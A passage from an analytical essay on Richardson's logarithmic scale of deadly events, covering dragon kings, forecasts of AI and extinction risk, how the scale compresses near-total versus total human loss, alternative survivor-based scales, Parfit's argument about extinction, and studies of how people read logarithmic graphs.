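Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum show how much freedom this leaves. *Can a war cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of curve to combatant deaths in the deadliest tenth of years, and *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* did much the same for conflicts in general. Both full titles include the answer "not on priors", meaning that the record alone gives no reason to expect extinction. Fitting only the deadliest years is sensible because the tail can fall faster than the rest of the curve. But conflicts killed between 0.175% and 0.63% of humanity in each of those years, and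 a curve that fits well in that range can still be badly wrong at 100%.

### Dragon kings

All of these estimates assume that the largest events are bigger versions of the smaller ones. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette argued that this is not true in many systems, and he called the exceptions dragon kings. *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines them as extreme events that belong to a different population from the rest because of an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in smaller events.

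His original example was the stock market. Very large drawdowns, or losses from a peak to the next low, happen 10 to 100 times as often as you would expect from ordinary ones, according to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024). Paris and London are also examples, since neither fits the rule that relates the sizes of other cities in its country. If deadly events have dragon kings too, extrapolating from smaller events underestimates how often the worst ones happen.

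The wars on record show no clear departure from the power law. The Second World War lies close enough to the line that the data pass the test for one. But a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides might well depart from it, because it could kill more people in a day than most wars do in years, and no such war is in the data. Cirillo and Taleb make the related point that a modern war could spread everywhere, whereas a war in ancient Italy couldn't reach Australia.

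If large events are just small ones that kept growing, nobody can predict them, because nothing distinguishes them at the start. Dragon kings might give warning signs, because the theory says a separate mechanism produces them. But statistical tests can find a dragon king only after it has happened, and after human extinction nobody would be left to run them. Sornette himself says there is no single method for diagnosing dragon kings.

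### What Steinhardt infers about AI

Fitting a power law to AI disasters would require a list of them. The deadliest crash in the AI Incident Database has a magnitude of 2.3, and an event that killed 10% of humanity would be 6.6 units higher. Even a longer list might not help much, since later AI systems would have little in common with the ones that caused the early incidents.

Steinhardt instead looked at what past catastrophes had in common and found three groups of causes: natural events on a regional or global scale, self-replicating organisms to which their victims aren't adapted, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. By his account, none of the many inventions since 1500 has directly caused a catastrophe of this size.

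He thought AI resembled the last two groups. A program can copy itself and adapt to new data, and developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. AI might also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. He therefore expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

He also looked at the extinction of other species. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with a normal rate of about 4%. Human hunters were probably the main cause. In his table, Africa south of the Sahara and Arabia lost 5% of their species, while Australasia lost 67%. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences.

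This comparison helps explain how a capable newcomer could be dangerous, but it doesn't give a rate. The 5% comes from historical data, however shaky, while the additional 10 points are Steinhardt's own judgement, and he left the justification for a later post. The result also depends on which comparison is used. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects comparisons for the share of species that a newly superintelligent species might drive to extinction, and they range from 0 to 67%. The averaging method matters too, since their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, about 13 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

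### Asking forecasters directly

The alternative is to ask people for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The economist Ezra Karger explained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the tournament asked separately about extinction and lesser catastrophes. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity. The median forecasts below are for any cause by 2100 and come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

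| Group | At least 10% of humanity dies | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Steinhardt's rate of 0.002 a year would give about 14% over the same period, which is between the two medians, so the forecasts are compatible with the historical record at this threshold. The two groups differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe but six on extinction, where there is no historical record to narrow the disagreement.

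Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, didn't materially move either side. The experts were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* puts the 5th percentile for extinction caused by AI by 2100 at about 1 in a million and the 95th at 37%, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

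Those forecasts are now four years old. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters about harm from AI for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The threshold for such an event was far below the death of 10% of humanity, so the result doesn't update the 2022 medians. The Delphi experts' probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 don't update them either, because they cover any harm of at least a million deaths or an equivalent loss.

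The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are so unreliable that they mislead governments. The spread of answers in the tournament supports this, as does the lack of past cases for forecasters to practise on. The objection is weaker for smaller disasters, because researchers will be able to check in 2050 whether an AI-driven event has killed many people, and so who was right.

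## How much of the gap between near-total and total loss does the scale show?

The scale shows almost none of the gap. With 8.3 billion people alive, the death of everyone has a magnitude of 9.919 and the death of 99% has a magnitude of 9.915. Scales that count survivors separate the two outcomes clearly, but they have no finite grade for extinction. Extinction can instead have its own category, but then someone has to decide how few survivors count as extinction.

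### The last one per cent

The United Nations projects a world population of about 8.3 billion on 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*. Killing half of that population would be magnitude 9.618, and killing 90% would be 9.873. Killing everyone would be only 0.046 higher than killing 90%.

The last 1% of humanity is 83 million people. A separate event that killed that many would have a magnitude of 7.9 and about five times as many deaths as the fighting in the Second World War. But those deaths add only 0.004 to the magnitude of an event that also kills the other 99%.

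Richardson's tolerance of half a unit is more than a hundred times larger than that. He centred his bands on whole numbers, so the top band would run from 9.5 to 10.5. Magnitude 9.5 is 3.16 billion deaths, or 38% of humanity. A war that left five billion people alive would be in the same band as one that killed everyone. The upper half of the band could never be used, because it starts at 10 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive.

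More decimal places help only a little. To one decimal place, any event that kills at least 85% of people has a magnitude of 9.9. To three, an event with 11 million survivors still has the same magnitude as extinction, and nobody knows the world population that precisely. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion for July 2026, about 100 million below the United Nations figure. If a war killed 99% of the United Nations figure, the death toll would roughly equal the Census Bureau's figure for the whole population.

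Near the top of the scale, you can't tell from a magnitude whether anyone survived unless you also know the population at the time. Hayes ended his American Scientist article with the remark that after a war of magnitude 9.8, "no one would say anything at all". That was true with about 6 billion people alive, the figure used in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Today a war of that magnitude would leave 2 billion survivors.

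### Why the top is so compressed

The difference in magnitude between two events depends on the ratio of their death tolls. Going from 99% dead to everyone dead raises the toll by about 1%, which adds about 0.004 to the magnitude. The increase is the same for a plane crash that kills 100 people instead of 99.

When the share of people killed rises from 90% to 99%, the death toll grows by 10%, but the number of survivors falls by nine-tenths, from 830 million to 83 million. From 99% to 99.9%, the death toll grows by less than 1%, and the number of survivors again falls by nine-tenths, to 8.3 million.

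If T is the population and L the number left alive, the distance from the top of the scale is

−log10(1 − L/T)

When L is small, the difference in score is roughly 0.434 × L/T, so it shrinks in proportion to the number of survivors. With 83 million survivors, it is 0.004. With 100 survivors, it is about 0.000000005, so distinguishing that outcome from extinction would take nine decimal places.

### A published scale with the same problem

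*A universal severity classification for natural disasters* (Caldera and Wirasinghe, 2021) proposed a scale from 0 to 10 that works much like Richardson's. Level 1 is 1 to 9 deaths, level 2 is 10 to 99, and each further level starts at ten times as many deaths as the one before. Level 10 starts at a billion deaths and has no upper limit. Caldera and Wirasinghe first called level 10 "apocalypse", but renamed it "Partial or Full Extinction" because of the first name's religious connotation.

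Level 10 starts at a billion deaths, which is 12% of humanity, so it covers everything from a disaster that seven in eight people survive to one that kills everyone. Calling this level "partial or full extinction" adds to the confusion, because a species with seven billion living members isn't partly extinct in any ordinary sense. *Innovative Universal Severity Classification System for Natural Disasters*, which presents a later version of the scale, keeps this definition.

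Caldera and Wirasinghe also estimated how often severe natural disasters would reach each level. They used EM-DAT records from 1977 to 2013, in which the deadliest disaster killed 300,000 people, which is level 6. Their preferred curve put the chance of a severe disaster reaching level 10 at 3 in 100 million. Another curve they tried put it at 2 in 10,000, several thousand times as high. Level 10 includes tolls below the world population, so neither figure is a probability of extinction. Under the preferred curve, tolls at or above the world population account for only about a tenth of the level 10 probability.

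### Counting survivors

One repair is to grade an event by the fraction of people who survive it:

−log10(L/T)

On this survivor scale, 90% dead is 1, 99% dead is 2 and 99.9% dead is 3. Each additional unit means a tenth as many survivors. The scale clearly separates near-total losses but gives much smaller losses scores close to zero. A war with the battle deaths of the Second World War would score 0.0009 against today's population. Every murder, riot and smaller war would score between that and zero, so the scale would have been useless to Richardson for comparing them.

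Another repair is to divide the dead by the survivors:

log10(D/L)

This scale is the logarithm of the odds that a randomly chosen person is among the dead, so I will call it the odds scale here, using "odds" in the statistical sense. If half of humanity is dead, the odds are even and the score is 0.

An event with more survivors than dead has a negative score. The scale is symmetrical, so 10% dead scores −0.954 and 90% dead scores +0.954.

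Adding 9.919, the magnitude of the whole population, to every score removes the negative numbers. A murder then scores 0 and a war with a million deaths scores 6, as on Richardson's scale. The two scales stay within 0.05 of each other up to 10% dead. Above that the difference grows, and 99% dead scores 11.9 on the shifted scale.

The shifted score also has a meaning in Hanson's model of disasters. His soft cutoff is 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, where S is a severity without an upper limit. Rearranging it gives

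S/T = D/(T − D) = D/L

The ratio of dead to survivors therefore equals Hanson's severity divided by the population, and the shifted score is the logarithm of that severity. The score can be calculated for any event, even if his model is wrong about how often such events happen.

The third repair keeps Richardson's magnitude and puts extinction in a separate category. The table uses a threshold of 5,000 survivors for that category, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 tournament.

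| Outcome | Survivor scale | Odds scale, unshifted | Magnitude with extinction separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million dead | 0.00005 | −3.919 | 6.000 |
| 1% dead (83 million) | 0.004 | −1.996 | 7.919 |
| 10% dead | 0.046 | −0.954 | 8.919 |
| Half dead | 0.301 | 0 | 9.618 |
| 90% dead | 1 | 0.954 | 9.873 |
| 99% dead | 2 | 1.996 | 9.915 |
| 830,000 survivors | 4 | 4.000 | 9.919 |
| 8,300 survivors | 6 | 6.000 | 9.919 |
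| 100 survivors | 7.919 | 7.919 | extinction |
| Everyone dead | no finite grade | no finite grade | extinction |

### No survivors, no grade

Neither the survivor scale nor the odds scale has a finite grade for total loss, because L is then zero. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation also stretches the top of the range and maps total loss to infinity. Richardson's scale has the same problem at the other end, where an event that kills nobody has no magnitude.

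An infinite grade sets extinction apart from every other outcome, but it is awkward to calculate with. The average grade of the possible outcomes is infinite whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in ten. Adding 1 to the number of survivors would keep the grades finite. Extinction would then score 9.919 on the survivor scale and a single survivor about 9.618. That gap of 0.3 has no practical meaning, since one person can't continue the species.

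Using either scale also requires a good count of the survivors. Suppose historians put the dead at 8.2 billion out of 8.3 billion, with an error of 1% either way. The number of survivors could then be anything from 18 million to 182 million, a tenfold range, which is a whole unit on either scale. Subtracting the dead from the population is therefore too imprecise, and historians would have to count the survivors directly. If that count were right to within a factor of three, the error would be about half a unit, the same as Richardson allowed for the dead.

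### How few survivors count as extinction?

A separate category avoids the problem of infinity, but its boundary is debatable. Hanson's figure of 100 survivors applied only if they lived close together. Luisa Rodriguez put the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people.

She did not expect a population that small to recover. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because small groups would struggle to grow food and droughts or storms could easily wipe them out. She still considered extinction "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors. She described the work as a first step and said she was more confident in some conclusions than in others.

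Her toy calculation shows why the number of survivors isn't enough to settle the matter. Suppose eight million people survive, and every group of survivors has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that all the groups die out depends on how the people are divided:

- in 800 groups of 10,000, it is about 1 in 3,000;
- in 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%;
- in eight groups of a million, it is 92%.

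The comparison exaggerates the advantage of small groups, since a group of a million should be much harder to wipe out than one of 10,000. Rodriguez also warns that the groups' fates may be linked, for example by a worldwide change in climate, which would make extinction more likely than calculated. Even so, a fixed threshold would put survivors who were together in the same category as survivors who were scattered, though their situations would be very different.

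Moving the extinction threshold from 100 survivors to 80,000 changes the highest magnitude below extinction by about 0.000004, so the choice hardly affects the rest of the scale. It matters a great deal for forecasts, though, because two people who use different thresholds can give different probabilities of extinction while expecting the same events.

### A scale of colours

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017; final version in *Futures*, 2018), Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a colour scale for risks to humanity. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid is. The colours depend mainly on the chance that a risk causes human extinction within 100 years.

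| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.00001% | the Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | loss of control of AI |
| Purple | imminent | a crisis on the brink of world war |

This scale is also logarithmic, but it measures probability instead of deaths. Green, yellow and orange each span a factor of 100, because experts seldom know such probabilities more precisely. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the exact figure often makes little difference to the right response. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth would call for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. Purple stands for urgency, and they thought no current risk deserved it.

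Turchin and Denkenberger colour disasters that leave survivors by their chance of leading to extinction. They assume this chance is at least 1% for a global catastrophe, which kills at least a billion people, and 10% for a collapse of civilisation. Several of their colours follow from these assumptions. They put the chance of a large agricultural shortfall, which could kill 10% of humanity, at about 1% a year, or 63% a century. Multiplying 63% by 1% gives a 0.6% chance of extinction, which is orange. For global warming, they put the chance of a billion deaths at about 1%, which gives a 0.01% chance of extinction, or yellow.

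The multipliers are guesses, and the 1% minimum for any global catastrophe looks high for at least one important case. Turchin and Denkenberger quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance of extinction in a severe nuclear winter at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower. With Oman's figures, a nuclear war with a 10% chance of happening would be yellow or green instead of orange.

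In a separate table, Turchin and Denkenberger do sort disasters by size, into global catastrophe, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction, the end of all life on Earth and the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe. The last three all have a magnitude of 9.919 on Richardson's scale, which counts only human deaths. But the table has no numerical boundary between collapse and extinction. Collapse means that a "small group of people survives", and Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that researchers disagree about what it involves.

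The size of a disaster can also affect its colour. The table gives AI that doesn't share human goals a 1% to 10% chance of destroying all life on Earth. That probability alone would make it orange, but Turchin and Denkenberger colour it red. They give risks from synthetic biology the same 1% to 10% chance of causing human extinction, and colour them orange. The difference presumably reflects the larger scale of the AI disaster, although they also allow scientists to agree on a colour when the probability is too uncertain to estimate.

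Readers can't convert a colour back into a number of deaths, and past events such as the Second World War have no colour. A colour also doesn't show whether anyone would survive, because an orange risk may be a likely disaster with billions of survivors or an unlikely one with none. Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately grouped extinction with global catastrophes that leave some survivors, because they expected the public and policymakers to react similarly to both. Both threaten people's own lives and call for similar prevention, they reasoned.

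## Does it matter that the scale hides that gap?

Hiding the gap matters when people use magnitudes to decide which disasters to prevent first. It hardly affects a record of past events, since even the Black Death is almost two units below the top of the scale. How much worse extinction would be than a near-total loss depends on whether people not yet born count and whether the survivors would recover.

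### Parfit's two differences

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

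His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history lasted a day, he wrote, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. (For 5,000 years of civilisation, it comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

Parfit thought two groups would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count all the happiness that future people would have had. The other group sees little value in a sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. If the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries, extinction would prevent them. Parfit's favourite example was ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

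### Counting only the people who exist

On the opposing view, a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to the people it strikes, and people who are never born can't suffer or miss anything. A war that kills 99% of humanity would then do nearly all the harm that extinction would, so the difference between peace and that war is far greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

This fits ordinary ideas about harm, but Parfit found a serious problem with it. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations, different people are alive than would have been otherwise. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy, and centuries later an accident kills thousands. Under a safer policy, those victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living, the choice wasn't worse for any of them. Most people still think it was wrong,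 but they can't explain why by pointing to anyone it made worse off.

The utilitarian position has a problem of its own. If extra people with lives worth living make the world better, and a few other assumptions that are hard to reject also hold, then the best outcome is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted he hadn't found a theory that avoids both problems. People who care about science and art can avoid this one more easily, since their reason doesn't depend on how many people will live.

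Neither view matches the magnitudes. The table below uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes this estimate. Bostrom considered 10^16 lives conservative.

| What is counted | Peace to 99% dead | 99% dead to everyone dead | Second difference relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people | 8.2 billion | 83 million | 1% |
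| Deaths and lost future lives, if survivors are sure to recover | 8.2 billion | 10 million billion | over a million times as large |
| Magnitude, starting from one death | 9.915 | 0.004 | 0.04% |

For someone who counts only existing people, the second difference should be 1% of the first, but on the magnitude scale it is about 23 times smaller than that. The second difference on the scale is nearly three billion times too small for someone who accepts Parfit's argument and Bostrom's estimate.

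With 10^16 future lives at stake, the second difference is greater even if each of those lives counts for only a millionth as much as a present one. But someone who strictly holds the opposing view gives no weight to lives that never begin, so a larger estimate of how many there could be wouldn't change their mind.

### Would the survivors recover?

Parfit's argument works only if the survivors have a good chance of the long future he describes, and in that passage he doesn't discuss how they would rebuild. Let q be the chance of a long future after peace and p the chance after a war that kills 99%. If the future is valuable enough to outweigh the deaths, the first difference is roughly proportional to q − p and the second to p. The second is then greater only if p is more than half of q, and ten times as great only if p is at least 91% of q. Someone who expects the survivors not to recover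 could therefore accept Parfit's view of the future's value and still call the first difference greater.

The best argument for recovery is the number of survivors. A war that killed 99% of today's population would leave 83 million people. Luisa Rodriguez considered extinction fairly unlikely even with 800,000, about a hundredth as many. If a social collapse as bad as the one in Robin Hanson's example then killed 49 out of 50 survivors, 1.7 million would be left, still twice her figure. There would also be plenty of time for 83 million people to return to today's population, which would take about 5,000 years at the growth rate Hanson assumed for 100 survivors. They would start with books, metal tools and domesticated crops, which the first farmers did not inherit.

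On the other hand, whatever killed 99% of people might keep killing. A nuclear winter or an engineered disease, for example, could hit every group of survivors at once.

Regaining the population is also easier than regaining civilisation. Miners and drillers have already taken much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution could be harder than the first. A society that did rebuild could make the same weapons again. Failing to rebuild would matter more to Parfit's second group than to his utilitarians, because hunter-gatherers can be happy for a million years without science.

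If 99% of people died, I think the species would be more likely to survive than to die out. It is much harder to say whether industry and science would return, because industrial civilisation has arisen independently only once. Both survival and recovery become less likely as the number of survivors falls.

### What people answer when asked

Thirty-five years after Parfit guessed what most people would think, Schubert and colleagues tested his guess. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They had lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the first and second or the second and third differed more in badness.

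The researchers tried four other versions. One replaced people with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery after 80% of people die. The last described a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share who found extinction "uniquely bad", the researchers' term for thinking the second difference was greater.

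| Version | British sample (1,251) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's guess was right. It would probably have held even more strongly with his own figure of 99% instead of 80%, because the first difference would have involved 99 times as many deaths as the second, rather than four times as many.

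Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The versions with zebras and sterilisation support the first point, although the effect of sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance in the American sample. The reminder supports the second, but it mentioned only the consideration on Parfit's side and still persuaded just half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans.

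The jump to 77% is harder to interpret. Schubert and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the future, but in that version participants were also told that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after losing 80%, which raised p to 1 in the earlier notation. Some may have changed their answer because recovery was now certain. Separating the two effects would require a version with a guaranteed recovery and an ordinary future.

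The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Without further information, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. In the two general samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might lead people to Parfit's view. They may be right, but the test measures a habit of thought, and professional philosophers still disagree about how much future people matter.

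### Reading a logarithmic axis

A reader who knows how logarithms work can allow for the compression. During the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers published logarithmic graphs of deaths for general readers, which let researchers test how many people can do this.

In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. The researchers asked both groups in which of two weeks deaths had increased more, and 84% answered correctly with the linear graph and 41% with the logarithmic one, according to their article for a London School of Economics blog, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020). For a similar question about an invented disease, the figures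 in their regression table imply 92% and 10%.

By April the logarithmic curve was flattening because deaths were growing more slowly in percentage terms, but more people were dying each week than before. Participants who judged by the slope picked the wrong week. Someone making the same mistake on Richardson's scale would read the small step from 9.915 to 9.919 as a small number of deaths.

The groups also predicted the total for a week later. On average, the group that saw the logarithmic graph predicted 71,250 deaths and the group that saw the linear one predicted 63,429. The true number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, so the people who misread the graph mostly didn't know it.

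Romano and colleagues also report that the axis changed people's policy preferences, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups barely differed on closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks until the researchers adjusted for other variables, including how well people understood the graphs, which the axis itself had affected. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, the unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no effect on support for confinement among 2,500 Canadians, but more than half of them already gave it 10 out of 10, so there was little room for a graph to raise it.

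Ryan and Evers (2020) did find an effect on attitudes. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, they report that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous and were less willing to act against it. Education reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Romano and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which even experts struggled with logarithmic axes.

Logarithmic axes work better for questions about growth rates. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that these axes helped people predict the course of an epidemic growing by around 31% at each step, because they turn steady growth into a straight line. All these experiments used curves of a single epidemic over time, so they are only indirect evidence about a chart of separate wars and disasters. But asking how many more people die in one event than in another is closer to the question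 that most of Romano's participants got wrong.

### Numbness to large numbers

A logarithmic scale may also match a bias that people already have. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers its magnitude by 0.30, while cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by only 0.004, although both save 1,000 people. Similarly, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that participants valued saving a given number of people less when more were at risk. They preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The researchers called this psychophysical numbing, after the way people become worse at noticing changes in a physical stimulus as it gets stronger.

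The finding has not held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies from 1997. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect, which Ziano and colleagues call sensitisation.

The psychologist Paul Slovic, one of the original team, argued more broadly in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many. Brain scans give this some support. Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, found that brain regions involved in empathy responded more to events that happened to one person than to events that happened to many. In July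 2026, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reported in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* that responses were weaker to larger numbers of people at risk, and to larger numbers of deaths in foreign countries. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean that someone would help less, and *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and those about many.

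Fear for one's own community seems to follow a different pattern. According to *The Risks We Dread*, people fear a risk that kills 100 members of their community more than one that kills 10, but they fear one that kills 1,000 about as much as one that kills 100. Both steps are one unit on Richardson's scale, so fear levels off even sooner than magnitude does.

Numbness to numbers can't explain all of Schubert's results. The catastrophes affected 80% and 100% in every version, yet the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad ranged from 23% to 77%. Their beliefs about the victims and the future must have mattered too.

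### A record of size or a measure of value?

A defender of Richardson's scale can reply that it was meant to measure how many people died, not how bad that was. Richardson left legality and political importance out of his definition, and the value of future people is at least as disputed as those.

This is a good defence of the scale as a record, because with enough decimal places anyone can convert a magnitude back into deaths and recover the last 83 million. That answers someone who counts only existing people, but it doesn't answer Parfit, whose objection also concerns people who would never be born. A count of deaths leaves those people out, whether it is plotted on a logarithmic or a linear scale.

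The defence fails when someone ranks risks by their grades. An accident certain to kill ten people has a magnitude of 1. Multiplying the magnitude of extinction by a 10% chance gives 0.99, so the accident would rank higher, although it has 10 expected deaths and the extinction risk has 830 million. The severity levels that experts use to rank AI risks avoid this result when people look at the probability of each level, but their top levels still combine extinction with disasters that most people survive. Those levels exist to set priorities, so their designers can't defend them by saying that the levels only record size.

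Turchin and Denkenberger group extinction with lesser catastrophes because both call for similar prevention. That reasoning is sound for measures that stop a disaster from starting, such as an agreement that makes nuclear war less likely, but it is a poor guide to measures that help only afterwards. A refuge that kept 10,000 people alive through an otherwise total catastrophe would lower the catastrophe's magnitude by about 0.0000005. Someone who counts only existing people would value the refuge at 10,000 lives, while for Parfit it could be worth more than everything else on the list, provided that 10,000 people are enough for humanity to recover.

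Real policies rarely separate the outcomes so neatly, but comparing them is still useful. McMahan (1986) made this point about nuclear deterrence and the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red" or dead, in which no policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. A government likewise can't choose between losing 99% of humanity and losing everyone, but it can spend money on making one or the other less likely, and for that it needs some idea of how much worse losing everyone would be.

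But showing people the gap might not change their priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight problems for society. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

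The researchers then tried to make the stakes clearer in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first said how likely a risk to a city of a million people would have to be to deserve the highest priority. When they answered the same question about everyone in the world, their median was 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who hadn't considered the city. If only the number of deaths mattered, the thresholds for the city and the world should differ far more than they did. Someone who required a 10% chance for the city would require only about 1 in 83,000 for the world.

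The comparison with the city also had no detectable effect on how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and problems such as healthcare. In a separate experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes had no detectable effect on this either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but they didn't test whether comparing near-total with total loss would change them.
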